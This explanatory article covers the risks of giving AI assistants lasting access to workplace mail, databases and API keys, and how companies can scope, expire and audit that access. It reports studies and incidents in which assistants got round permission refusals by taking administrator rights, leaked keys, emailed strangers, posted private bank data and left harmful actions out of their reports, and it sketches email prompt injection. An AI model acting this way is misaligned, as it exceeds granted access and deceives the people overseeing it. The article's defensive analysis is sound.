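# Giving AI assistants standing access to workplace email, databases and API keys

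## What an employee hands over when connecting an AI assistant

AI assistants, which many researchers call agents, are programs built on language models that can call outside services for a user, for example to search a mailbox, query a database or issue an invoice. To use a service, an assistant needs a credential, which is data the service accepts as proof that the caller is authorized. Someone at the company has to supply it. The connection usually lasts longer than the task it was set up for. Standing access is permission that stays usable between tasks until it expires or someone removes it.

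A connector links an assistant to an outside service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that gives assistants a consistent way to reach tools and data. A single connection can involve more parties than the employee sees. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the user, the host program, MCP clients, the MCP servers that offer the tools, the authorization servers that issue credentials, and the databases or online services behind them.

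Joan Tilley, an invented employee, manages accounts at a company that sells kitchen equipment to restaurants. When customers write to her about late deliveries and wrong invoices, she looks up the order in the company's sales database, checks its card payment service, sometimes issues a refund there, and writes back. She wants an AI assistant to do the lookups and draft the replies, so one afternoon she spends perhaps ten minutes connecting it to her mailbox, the database and the payment service. She clicks through a sign-in page for the mailbox. She then types in a database username and password that the sales team has shared for years, for an account that can both read and change orders. Finally, she copies an API key, a secret string that identifies a caller to a service, from the payment service and pastes it into the assistant's settings.

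### The mailbox: an OAuth connection

The sign-in page is part of OAuth, the common standard by which a user lets one program act on an account at another service without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with the earlier practice of giving other programs the password. The program had to store the password, typically in readable form. It gained far more access than it needed, and the owner could not limit that access to part of the account or to a set period. The owner could cut off one program only by changing the password, which cut off all of them. A break-in at any one program exposed everything the password protected.

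OAuth uses a separate credential instead of the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of the standard's next version, sets out the general procedure. In Joan's case, it works as follows.

1. The assistant's software sends Joan's browser to the mail provider's authorization server, the part of the provider's system that issues credentials. The request identifies the assistant and lists the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail or sending mail.
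2. Joan signs in there, with her password and whatever second check her company requires. The assistant receives neither.
3. The provider shows a consent screen with the assistant's name and the permissions it requests. Joan approves, and the provider records a consent grant: this application may use these scopes on this account.
4. The provider sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code, a temporary credential that works once.
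5. The assistant's software exchanges the code for an access token and, usually, a refresh token. This exchange runs directly between the software and the provider.
6. To read a message, the software sends the access token to the mail service along with its request. The service checks the token and returns the message.

Joan may also need other people's approval. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, requires an owner of a team or enterprise account to enable its Google connectors before individual users can sign in. OpenAI says that an administrator on the Google side may have to approve additional scopes.

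The assistant uses an access token for its daily work, and the token is short-lived. A sample response in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard on how programs present such tokens, sets the lifetime at 3,600 seconds. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* keeps the same one-hour default because, if the ministry allowed eight hours and someone stole a token, it could not end that session until the eight hours had passed.

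The refresh token keeps the assistant connected after the access token's hour runs out. When the access token expires, the mail service returns an error to the assistant's next request. The assistant's software then sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token, without Joan seeing anything. The software can repeat this for as long as the refresh token stays valid, which depends on the provider. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a token whose expiry date moves forward provided the program uses it at least once every seven days. Microsoft sets a default of 90 days for most applications and issues a new refresh token at each use, so an assistant in regular use may never reach the limit. Administrators can change the lifetime of Microsoft's access tokens but not of its refresh tokens.

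In practice, Joan's standing access to the mailbox consists of the refresh token and the consent grant behind it. Tabata considers refresh tokens particularly important for assistants, which may keep working across several systems long after the user's first request. Microsoft ties a refresh token to a user and an application rather than to a particular service, so the application can use one refresh token to get access tokens for mail, calendar and files if it has permission for each.

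### Who holds the tokens

An access token is normally a bearer credential, meaning that it works for whoever holds it, so a stranger with a copy can open the mailbox. Hardt and colleagues recommend a stronger form, which the service accepts only if the program also proves that it knows a secret. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification prescribes the plain bearer form, with the token attached to every request.

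Refresh tokens have more protection. Only the authorization server accepts them, and Hardt requires that server to check, wherever it can, that the program presenting the token is the one that received it. An assistant that runs on its maker's servers can have its own secret for this check. The check is weaker for an application on Joan's laptop, because anyone with the application could extract a secret built into it.

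Where the tokens are stored depends on where the connector runs. Anthropic keeps the credentials for remote connectors in its own token vault, encrypted at rest, whereas its desktop extensions run on the employee's computer and store credentials there. With a remote connector, a working token for Joan's mailbox is therefore stored on another company's systems, and Joan has no copy to inspect. The connector's operator may also hold a credential. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server may accept only tokens meant for it and may not pass them along, so a connector that stands between the assistant and a separate mail service needs a second credential for that service, which the operator keeps.

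### What scopes limit

OAuth's designers introduced scopes so that a program could hold less power than the person who approved it. Hardt gives the example of a customer who lets a printing service fetch photographs from a photo-sharing site without giving it the password. A program that only needs to read data can request a read-only scope and receive a token that cannot change anything. The standard leaves each provider to define its own scopes. The provider attaches them to the tokens it issues and may grant less than the program requested, and the service that hosts the data has to enforce them. Scopes are usually divided by product and kind of action. A token for Google's calendar does not give access to the user's contacts, but the program can use it to access the calendar as often as it likes while the token is valid.

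Scopes are meant to support least privilege, an older rule of computer security that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. How closely a consent screen follows this rule depends on which scopes the provider offers and which the program requests. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, ChatGPT requests the Gmail scope gmail.modify, which covers reading, composing and sending mail and excludes only immediate permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Joan wanted drafts, but by approving this scope she would have allowed sending as well. For Google Contacts, ChatGPT requests only read access. Scopes name kinds of action rather than particular actions, and *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic mismatch with the way assistants work.

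A scope cannot give the assistant more access than the employee has. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that scopes restrict the application and leave the user's own permissions unchanged, and Anthropic says that Claude mirrors the permissions an employee already has in Google Workspace. The assistant can therefore reach only what the granted scopes cover and Joan could open herself. For someone with ten years of mail, that is a lot of material, most of it unrelated to late deliveries.

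Least privilege is also harder to apply to an assistant than to a printing service. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that the user states a goal while the assistant chooses the steps, and that different ways of reaching the same goal require different permissions. When Joan connects the mailbox, she cannot list what the assistant will need later. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification allows permissions to grow. When a request fails because the token lacks a scope, the client asks for a new token that covers the earlier scopes plus the missing one.

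### The database login and the API key

The database connection has no consent screen. The connector logs in with the username and password and can do whatever that account can, which here means reading and changing orders. This arrangement has all the faults that Hardt listed in 2012. The connector has to store the password. Joan cannot limit the assistant to this month's orders, or limit its access to the weeks before the end of the quarter. The database administrator cannot revoke only the assistant's access, because changing the password locks out the whole sales team until everyone has the new one. The administrator could reduce the account's permissions, but that would restrict everyone who uses it.

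If the connector is a small program on Joan's own laptop, the connection may not use OAuth at all. The Model Context Protocol specification excludes such local servers from its OAuth procedure and has them take credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. Those settings often come from a plain text file.

The payment service's API key is used much like an access token. The bearer method that Jones and Hardt describe works with tokens from any source, and many services accept API keys the same way, as a string in the header of each request. But the mail provider made Joan's access token for one application, with one person's approval, and the token lasts about an hour. The payment service made the key for the company's account, at the request of whoever was using the settings page, and such keys often have no expiry date. No consent grant records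 that the assistant has the key. If the company's website uses the same key, the key doesn't show which of them sent a request. Some services let the person who creates a key restrict it to certain operations; Joan's key can look up payments and issue refunds.

The table sets Joan's connections side by side.

| | Mailbox, through OAuth | Sales database, through a shared login | Payment service, through a pasted API key |
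|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the credential | The mail provider's authorization server, after Joan or an administrator approves | The database administrator, who creates the account | The payment service, when someone with access to the company's settings creates a key |
| What limits it | The scopes on the grant, within Joan's own permissions | The privileges of the database account | The permissions on the key, which may cover the whole company account |
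| When it expires | Access token: often after about an hour. Refresh token: after days or months, and use may extend it | When the administrator changes the password, unless the database sets an expiry date | Often never |
| Who can cancel it | Joan, her administrator or the mail provider, for this assistant alone | The database administrator, for everyone who shares the login | Whoever manages the company's keys, for every program that uses this one |
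| What the service's log shows | Joan's account, and often the application's identifier | The name of the shared account, and often the address of the connecting computer | The key, or the company account it belongs to |

### Acting as the employee or under a separate identity

When the assistant answers a customer, the message leaves from Joan's address, and the customer has no reason to think that anyone else wrote it. The mail provider's log may record which application obtained the token, which the database and the payment service cannot do, but that doesn't prove the same application sent the message. Hardt acknowledges that the 2012 standard gives a service no way to confirm that the program presenting an access token is the one that received it. Sharma and colleagues add that a server cannot distinguish one action under a token from any other action that the scope permits. The server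 therefore receives a valid token and an approved scope whether Joan requested the reply or knows nothing about it.

The second kind of reply is possible because of prompt injection, in which an assistant follows instructions that someone has placed in material it reads. Anyone can send Joan an email containing a line that tells the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the mail service receives an ordinary request from an approved application. Ibrahim and Li describe how instructions hidden in documents can also lead an assistant to send data out. The instructions in Joan's email could reach the sales database and the payment service too, because the same assistant holds the credentials for all three.

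A company can instead give the assistant its own account. Google offers service accounts, which belong to an application rather than a person. No employee goes through a consent screen, and the application uses a private key to sign its request for an access token, then calls Google's services as the service account. Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in a team's chat channels, takes a similar approach when connecting to Google Drive, Calendar and Gmail. Anthropic describes the credential as Claude's own, "not a person's". The administrator who sets it up either signs in with a Google account or supplies a service-account key. Anthropic suggests the key for companies that want a dedicated non-human identity whose access can be audited.

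If the assistant has a separate identity, its actions can be logged under its own name, and it starts with no access. It can open only the files that someone has shared with it, whereas an assistant acting as Joan could open everything she can. Closing its account doesn't affect hers. But a separate identity can still have broad access. Administrators can give a Google service account domain-wide delegation, which lets it act for users across the whole organization, far beyond Joan's own access. When a team shares one assistant with one credential, what each colleague can learn through it depends on the assistant's permissions rather than their own, and the service's log may no longer show who made a request.

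Ibrahim and Li argue that an assistant should have its own identity, separate from the user's, and act only under a delegation from a user, and that the service should check each action against both. Some tokens can already carry the necessary information. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a format with a field for the acting party, which lets a service trace a request back to the person or organization that authorized it. Most organizations do not yet give agents their own identities. According to figures cited in the paper, 21.9% do, 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, and the rest use credentials that belong to people.

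## Deciding whether an assistant needs standing access

Joan set up her three connections in ten minutes, and they may stay open for years. How much harm they do in that time depends on how often something goes wrong, how long the access stays open, how much it reaches, and how much of the damage someone can undo. As a rough guide, these multiply:

expected harm per year = incidents per hour × hours open × loss per incident × share of the loss that nobody can recover

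Scoping a credential, or narrowing what it permits, lowers the loss per incident. Setting an expiry date reduces the number of hours the credential works, as does revoking it, or making it invalid before that date. A company can control both the scope and the hours, whereas how often an assistant makes mistakes depends largely on the model and its maker. By scoping and revoking credentials, a company can limit the damage from an incident without predicting what the incident will be.

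Harm can happen in three ways. The assistant can make a mistake, someone else's text can steer it (as with the email that tells Joan's assistant to forward invoices), or a thief can take the credentials and use them directly. Expiry protects well against theft but much less against mistakes and steering.

### What the idle hours expose

Suppose Joan's assistant needs the payment service for 20 minutes a week, on Friday afternoons, when she settles disputed invoices. That is about 17 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the API key is idle 99.8% of the time.

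A thief can use the key in any of those idle hours. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defenses by trying to break in, gave a warning about the assistant OpenClaw that Krebs on Security (2026) reported. If users misconfigure OpenClaw so that the web page for managing it is open to the internet, outsiders can read its whole configuration file, including every API key and OAuth secret it uses. A key that stopped working on Friday evening would be useless to someone who read the file on Sunday. Thieves can also get credentials through another company that holds them, as in the breach at the cloud company Vercel.

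Some invented figures show how the terms combine. Assume there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the key, and that the assistant makes one serious mistake per 200 hours of use. Assume also that every incident causes the largest financial loss possible with that key, and that the company recovers a quarter of the money.

| Expected loss per year | Key always valid, refunds up to $40,000 | Key valid 17 hours a year, refunds up to $40,000 | Key always valid, refunds up to $2,000 |
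|---|---|---|---|
| From theft | $300 | $0.60 | $15 |
| From the assistant's mistakes | $2,600 | $2,600 | $130 |

Disabling the key between Fridays nearly eliminates the loss from theft, but it doesn't prevent mistakes, because the assistant makes them during the 17 hours when Joan needs it connected. The assistant that deleted the production data of the software company PocketOS was working on a task at the time. Disabling the key doesn't prevent prompt injection either, since a malicious email can wait in the inbox until the assistant next reads it. A cap on refunds reduces the loss whatever the cause.

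The reduction for theft is overstated, though, because it assumes that thefts happen at random times. Someone who has already broken into the system where the assistant keeps its credentials can wait for Friday. Malicious software on Joan's laptop is more likely to run while she is working. Twenty minutes may also be enough to copy a large amount of data, and revoking the key does not recover the copies. If the service issues credentials for a fixed hour, the key is valid for 52 hours a year rather than 17, though that is still only 0.6% of the time.

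For mistakes, the calculation errs in the other direction if Joan also uses the assistant for other work. Suppose she runs it for ten hours a week and leaves the payment key attached throughout. The assistant could misuse the key in any of 520 hours a year, although it needs the key for only 17. Closing the connection after each session that needs the key would remove the other 503 hours. The gap is wider for an assistant that never stops running. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes one example, OpenAI's dots, as "always on" helpers for ChatGPT and workplace chat.

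### Mistakes with no attacker involved

Nobody records every step an assistant takes in an office, so it is hard to measure how often assistants go wrong there by themselves. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured this under artificial conditions by giving assistants harmless requests, such as summarizing a file, and arranging for something ordinary to fail. They defined an accidental meltdown as unsafe or harmful behavior in response to such a failure, when nobody had attacked or misled the assistant.

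The experiment had seven scenarios:

- a file that did not exist
- a script that lacked a software component
- a file that the assistant had no permission to read
- a protected file that required administrator rights
- a web address that returned a "not found" error
- a web page that loaded without the requested details
- a website that refused requests because it had received too many

Jha and colleagues ran four agent programs: Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent, OpenAI's Codex and Claw Code. They ran them with eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, most often GPT-5. A smaller trial used Anthropic's Claude Code with the Opus 4.8 model.

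In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the assistant did at least one thing graded as medium or high severity. Medium meant a risk that was broad or more than negligible, and high meant a substantial consequence for privacy, security, safety or outsiders. Affected runs contained two such behaviors on average. The assistants left about half of these behaviors out of their final reports to the user, including 41% of those they had carried out successfully. Joan could therefore read a report that mentions no problems and have no reason to check further.

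The errors do seem to have triggered these behaviors. Jha and colleagues applied the same grading to 406 successful runs without an injected error and flagged three behaviors, one rated medium and none high. Runs with errors also took two to three times as many steps, and those with meltdowns were longer than those without. An assistant that cannot do what the user asked tends to keep looking for another way.

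One assistant lacked permission to open a local file. It searched the computer, found a log of administrator commands, and learned from it that it could use administrator rights. It then printed all the settings in its environment, including the protected value it was looking for and the researchers' own OpenAI API key. Another assistant tried to download a dataset from a website that kept refusing its requests. It found the site owner's résumé through an outside service, took an email address from it, and wrote to the owner asking for the data. The message was never delivered because the email tool was a simulation, but Joan's mailbox connection would have sent it under her name.

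These results do not translate directly to an office. The 65% applies to runs in which something had already failed, so it is not the chance of trouble in a normal week. Jha and colleagues gave Codex, Claw Code and Claude Code full access to files and the command line, which they argue is how many people run such programs. An assistant with only a mail connector cannot search a disk or take administrator rights, though it can still email a stranger or falsely claim success. The researchers call their findings a lower bound on what can occur. That is reasonable for the kinds of behavior that can occur, but 65% is probably too high a rate for an assistant with a few narrow connectors.

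The grading adds some uncertainty because a language model did most of it. On a sample of 260 behaviors, the model agreed with human experts 96.5% of the time about the type and 89.2% about the severity. When a second model graded 150 of the runs with meltdowns, the two models agreed in 82% of them that a meltdown had occurred.

Most of the runs used GPT-5, which is more than a year old. Newer models may behave differently, but the study gives little reason to expect them to behave better. Five of the 13 types of behavior became more common with each more capable OpenAI model, and asking a model to reason for longer did not reduce meltdowns. In the trial with Opus 4.8, the study's most recent Anthropic model, 53 of 80 runs contained a medium- or high-severity behavior. Opus 4.8 was more open about this behavior, leaving 32% of it undisclosed. The behavior was also more common in a mode that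 tells the model to persist until it reaches a goal, with 52 instances against 39 in ordinary use.

Permission errors matter most to anyone planning to narrow an assistant's permissions. Across 72 runs in which GPT-5 lacked permission to read a file, the grading counted 22 instances of assistants planning, testing or using administrator rights to get around the refusal. A narrow scope produces refusals by design, so it works only if the outside service enforces it and the assistant cannot reach a broader credential, such as the shared database password in a text file on Joan's laptop. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case much like the experiment, in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the settings on the computer instead, and leaked live passwords.

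Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to Joan's in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave assistants email accounts, chat access, files and lasting memory in a live laboratory, then tried to provoke failures. According to Jha and colleagues, the assistants violated privacy and took insecure actions, often out of proportion to what users had asked for. Because the testers were looking for failures, the exercise shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

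Anthropic has found similar workarounds in its own models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

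An assistant can also do damage without bypassing any restriction. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified*, describes how Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, connected Grok Bot, an assistant from Elon Musk's AI company, to his bank account. The assistant posted a "monthly financial audit" under his name in his company's executive Slack channel. The post listed his checking balance, his card payments and the cost of the home gym he was building in a barn. When Mac confronted the assistant, it accepted the blame and said it would delete the post if it was still up.

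The case rests on Mac's own account and screenshots. The assistant needed the bank data for the audit, so even if its access had been limited to that task, it would still have had the data when it made the mistake. A Slack permission that let it write only to Mac would have prevented the leak. Deleting the post could not undo the leak, because colleagues had already seen the figures. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) adds that the leak came after several agents had shared one cloud computer, which suggests that separating private work from company work would also have helped.

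### Objections to limiting access

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can show employees a list of planned layoffs if someone has left the list open to the whole company. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see. Some would therefore blame whoever left the list open, and say the company should repair its file permissions and leave the assistant alone. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security experts still consider the risk real, because employees have permission to see so much.

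The objection is right about where the excess comes from, and repairing file permissions would also protect the company against careless employees. But many excessive permissions have done no harm only because nobody used them. Joan can open every folder on the shared drive but has never had a reason to. An assistant that searches all of them for an answer uses permissions she had forgotten about, and text that would not fool her can steer it. Repairing a whole company's permissions can also take years, while someone can narrow one connection in an afternoon.

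A more serious objection is that access makes assistants useful. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* reports that the more access people give them, the more capable they can be. Veronica Rivera, a Georgia Tech security researcher interviewed for the article, compares using an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list", and says that both the help and the risk depend on which keys you hand over.

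Bains, Smerdon and Jenks (2026), in *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot*, describe work that suits standing access. At SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok Bot, five bots each run an accounting job from start to finish and involve a person only when the work needs judgment or approval. Contracts and customer questions arrive all day, so the bots would save little work if someone had to reopen each connection. Because the bots are busy for much of the day, revoking their access between jobs would only slightly reduce the time they hold it without using it. The authors are promoting their own company's product, so their account is weak evidence of how well the bots perform. Even so, they emphasize that each bot has a carefully limited responsibility. One checks contracts and opens or closes customer accounts, while another generates invoices. The example therefore supports long-lasting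 access but not unrestricted access.

Refusing or interrupting access also makes the assistant less useful, which a cautious security team can easily ignore because the loss falls on other people. If the assistant saves Joan two hours a week and reconnecting it takes two minutes, she loses less than 2% of the benefit by opening the payment connection only on Fridays. If she had to reconnect the mailbox for each of 30 customer messages a day, she would spend an hour a day on it and soon give up. Jha and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they considered stopping any run that exceeded a set number of steps. In a preliminary analysis, they found that this could prevent meltdowns only by greatly reducing usefulness.

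Frequent approvals can also fail because people may stop reading the requests. Furze's *Claude “Hacked” My Website (But It Didn’t Go Rogue)* cites data showing that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. This suggests that a consent screen Joan sees 30 times a day would offer little protection, though it doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, since most of them probably concern safe, routine commands. Per-task access works better when the credential expires automatically and Joan only occasionally has to make a decision.

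Executives have also given secretaries access to their mailboxes for decades, usually for as long as the secretary held the job. Standing access can therefore be reasonable, but several things made it tolerable with secretaries. A secretary usually remembers a warning, whereas the coding assistant in Udinmwen's report repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions. A secretary who posted the boss's bank balance to the whole executive team would normally admit it before anyone asked. Nobody can copy a secretary, but a thief can copy a bearer credential and use it from another country. Secretaries do make mistakes and fall for fraudulent emails, so sensible companies never let them move large sums alone, and an assistant needs at least that limit.

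### Choosing between no access, access per task and standing access

An assistant should not have access to a service if the employee can easily do the work without a connection, for instance by pasting in the two disputed invoices. It should also not have access if a single mistake could cause a loss that the company can neither bear nor reverse, and no available permission scope would prevent it. A shared credential is another reason to refuse access, because the company cannot revoke it for the assistant alone.

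Per-task access suits occasional work that someone can describe in advance. A standing credential for such work would be idle most of the time, so ending access after each task removes most of the exposure to theft with little inconvenience. The service should end access automatically, because employees forget to do it. Per-task access still needs a narrow scope, since the assistant can do anything the scope permits while it is connected.

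Standing access is justified when work arrives often or unpredictably and reopening the connection each time would use up much of the benefit. The company should then be able to answer yes to the following questions:

- Does the scope cover only what this work needs?
- Can an administrator revoke this credential without disrupting anyone else?
- Can someone undo the assistant's actions, or does a person approve the ones that nobody can undo?
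- Does a named person check the service's own log, given that assistants leave so much out of their reports?
- Is there a date on which the access ends unless someone renews it?

Joan's three connections call for different access. Customers write to her all day, so the mailbox is a fair candidate for standing access to read messages and draft replies, provided that she sends the replies herself. The case is weaker if the only available scope includes sending, as ChatGPT's does for Gmail. The database lookups are just as frequent, but the assistant should wait until the administrator creates a separate account that can read orders but not change them, rather than use the sales team's shared login. The assistant needs access to the payment service only on Fridays, with a key that can look up payments. Joan can issue the refunds herself.

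## Finding and approving the connections employees make

A company can limit an assistant's access only if it knows the assistant is connected. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, announced that an intruder had reached its systems through an AI product that Vercel had never bought but an employee had connected to a work account.

### How a stolen token led into Vercel

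The product came from Context.ai, which in June 2025 released an office suite whose AI assistants could write documents and act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) covers the start of the breach, and Vercel (2026) describes the rest. Together they give this sequence:

1. At least one Vercel employee signed up for the suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions.
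2. In March 2026 an intruder entered Context.ai's cloud systems and probably copied OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users.
3. The intruder appears to have used one of those tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's mail and office software, and took over the employee's account there.
4. From that account the intruder got into the employee's account on Vercel's own platform, and then into an internal Vercel environment.
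5. The intruder listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, the startup settings of their programs, which often include API keys and database passwords.

Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more accounts. It told customers to replace the exposed keys and passwords, and it closed the incident on October 16, almost six months after announcing it.

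The two companies agree on the route but stress different failures. Context.ai says Vercel's own OAuth settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad permissions. Vercel says the compromise of Context.ai's application may have affected hundreds of users at many organizations, and doesn't mention its own settings or the "Allow All" choice.

Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the theft to February, when a Context.ai employee's computer was infected with Lumma Stealer, malicious software that copies saved passwords and login data. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. Trend Micro labels the infection confirmed, though Context.ai's statement doesn't mention it. The paper's first version said the intruder had been inside for 22 months, but Trend Micro later corrected this to about two.

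Nobody has publicly explained how the intruder got from the employee's Google account into Vercel's systems. An OAuth token for mail and files doesn't normally let its holder sign in to anything else. Trend Micro suggests that the intruder may have used the company's single sign-on, found passwords in the employee's mail or files, or gone through another connected tool. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspects that AI accelerated the attack, but he infers this mainly from the intruder's speed and knowledge of Vercel.

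The best place for Vercel's security team to find the connection to Context.ai was Google's record of the applications that employees had approved. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so the team could not have found the connection in contracts or invoices. It also could not have relied on a warning from Context.ai, which discovered the break-in in March but learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens. Vercel later published the application's identifier so that other companies could search their own records for it.

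A similar theft in August 2025 reached many more companies. Thieves took OAuth tokens from Drift, a sales chat product owned by Salesloft, and used them to enter hundreds of customers' systems. That figure comes from Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of Polygraf AI, quoted in SecurityBrief UK. These customers had connected Drift deliberately. A rule requiring approval might have stopped the Vercel employee, but it would have done little for companies that had already approved Drift.

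Thieves have kept targeting companies that hold other people's credentials. In October 2026 the makers of the coding tool OpenCode said that a breach of its Console service might have exposed AI model API keys belonging to 1.4% of users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Arghire (2026) reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers have been harvesting such credentials to run models at the victims' expense.

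### Whose consent the screen records

When Joan connects her mailbox, only she sees the consent screen. Much of the mail belongs to her employer or came from restaurant owners who wrote to her about their invoices, but nobody asks the employer or the owners for consent. The customers whose keys the intruder read at Vercel were even further from the decision, because they had no dealings with Context.ai.

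Employees may also misunderstand the permission screen. In Security Point Break's *The App You Forgot About Is Still Reading Your Email*, Abhishek Agrawal, chief executive of the security company Material Security, says most users assume they are allowed to do whatever the software lets them do and expect the security team to have blocked anything dangerous. If the security team expects employees to judge each request, nobody examines it.

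The timing of approvals makes this worse. Ashley Rose, who runs the security company Living Security, points out that people approve access when they want to use a product, but nothing comparable later prompts them to withdraw it. She proposes a quarterly statement, like one from a bank, that lists each person's active and forgotten connections in plain English. That would help Joan remember what she connected, though she still could not judge how well a vendor protects its tokens.

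Administrators of Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 can list the applications that employees have approved for mail and files. Aaron Parecki, a longtime contributor to OAuth, says administrators cannot see connections to the many smaller services a company uses unless those services show them. Material Security's description of access with no visibility for the IT department and no separate record of what the AI tool did is therefore closer to the truth for these smaller services, and too strong for mail and files in Google Workspace or Microsoft 365.

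### Listing what employees have already approved

In Google Workspace, an administrator can make a first inventory in an afternoon. Google documents the steps:

1. In the Admin console, open Security, then "Access and data control", then "API controls", and choose "Manage App Access".
2. Open the list of accessed apps, which are applications that have used the company's Google data. It gives the number of users and the Google services involved.
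3. Click an application to see its identifier and the exact scopes it requests.
4. Download the list as a spreadsheet, which includes the scopes.

New connections usually take 24 to 48 hours to appear. The administrator can also see one employee's connected applications on that person's account page, as TechRepublic's *How to manage third party app API access in Google Workspace* describes. On Enterprise and some other plans, Google's *OAuth grant activity report* ranks applications by how fast their approvals are growing, which can show that a new assistant is spreading through a department.

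Companies that use Microsoft 365 manage applications in Entra, Microsoft's system for accounts and sign-in. Under "Enterprise apps", each application's page shows the permissions that users and administrators have granted. The audit log shows who granted them and when. The security company Red Canary investigated a case in which an employee connected ChatGPT to a work mailbox on December 2, 2025. According to Tech Newsday's *Non-admin consent in Entra ID opens door to email compromise* (2026), Entra logged two events, "Add service principal" (the creation of a record for the application in the company's directory) and "Consent to application", with a shared identifier that let investigators match them. Another field identifies the organization that owns the application, which helps to distinguish the real ChatGPT, the one used in this case, from an imitation with the same name.

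A large company may find hundreds of applications, many of them harmless calendar or survey tools. The administrator can start with the permissions that could do the most damage.

| What the application can do | Google scope | Microsoft permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read |
| Read and change mail | gmail.modify, or mail.google.com for full control | Mail.ReadWrite |
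| Send mail as the employee | gmail.send; gmail.compose, gmail.modify and mail.google.com also allow it | Mail.Send |
| Change mailbox settings, including some that can forward mail | gmail.settings.basic, gmail.settings.sharing | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite |
| Read every file the employee can open | drive.readonly, drive | Files.Read.All, Sites.Read.All |
| Read chat messages | chat.messages.readonly, chat.messages | Chat.Read |

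In Microsoft's system, the offline_access permission also matters because it lets an application obtain refresh tokens. The ChatGPT connection that Red Canary investigated had both offline_access and Mail.Read.

The administrator should check whose accounts are involved as well as which permissions were granted, because the same scope exposes far more in a finance director's mailbox than in a new analyst's. Applications with broad permissions and only one or two users also deserve an early look, so sorting the list by number of users can mislead. Someone has probably already noticed an application with 300 users, but the Context.ai suite may have had only one user at Vercel.

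Unused grants take more work to find, because the columns Google describes for its list don't include the date of last use. The administrator can compare the list with the OAuth audit log, which Trend Micro says Google keeps for six months by default on many plans. If an application has done nothing in that time, the administrator can probably revoke its access. An assistant may keep checking a mailbox every few minutes for an employee who no longer reads its summaries, so the administrator has to ask employees whether they still need the active connections.

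Comparing grant owners with the current staff list shows which grants belong to people who have left. Closing an employee's account normally ends the access that depended on it. But companies often keep a former salesperson's mailbox open so customers' messages still reach someone, and an assistant connected to it may keep reading them. An administrator may also have approved an application for the whole company at the request of someone who has since left. That approval doesn't depend on the former employee's account, so it needs a new owner or an end date.

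### What employees can approve by default

Whether Joan could have connected her mailbox on her own depends largely on her employer's mail provider. Google's default setting, "Allow users to access any third-party apps", lets an application that the administrator has never reviewed request any data in the user's account that the company has not restricted. Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests* describes such applications as blocked by default, but it probably applies to companies that have already tightened the setting, since only they need the request procedure it explains.

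Microsoft was similarly permissive but has become stricter. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) announced that from late October 2025 an administrator would have to approve outside applications that read mail, calendars, chats or meetings. Microsoft (2026) extended the rule to contacts and tasks from June. The change applies to companies that let Microsoft manage their consent policy, which is the default for new customers. Companies with their own policy keep it, which may explain why an employee could still grant ChatGPT the Mail.Read permission in December 2025.

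Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether users can, by default, let an application into their mailboxes. Microsoft still tells administrators in its guide to consent settings that users can. The two dated announcements and *Manage app consent policies*, which lists the excluded permissions one by one, indicate that users cannot, and are more likely to be right. An administrator should check the company's own settings rather than rely on either description.

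The stricter policy still has gaps. The listed exclusions omit Mail.Send, so an employee may be able to approve an application that can send mail but not read it. Microsoft also exempts several popular mail programs, including Apple Mail, Spark and Thunderbird, and mail programs can have built-in AI assistants. Administrators who want to review those exemptions should take the programs' identifiers from their own directory. *Manage App Consent Policies* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that in August strings that look like placeholders replaced the published identifiers.

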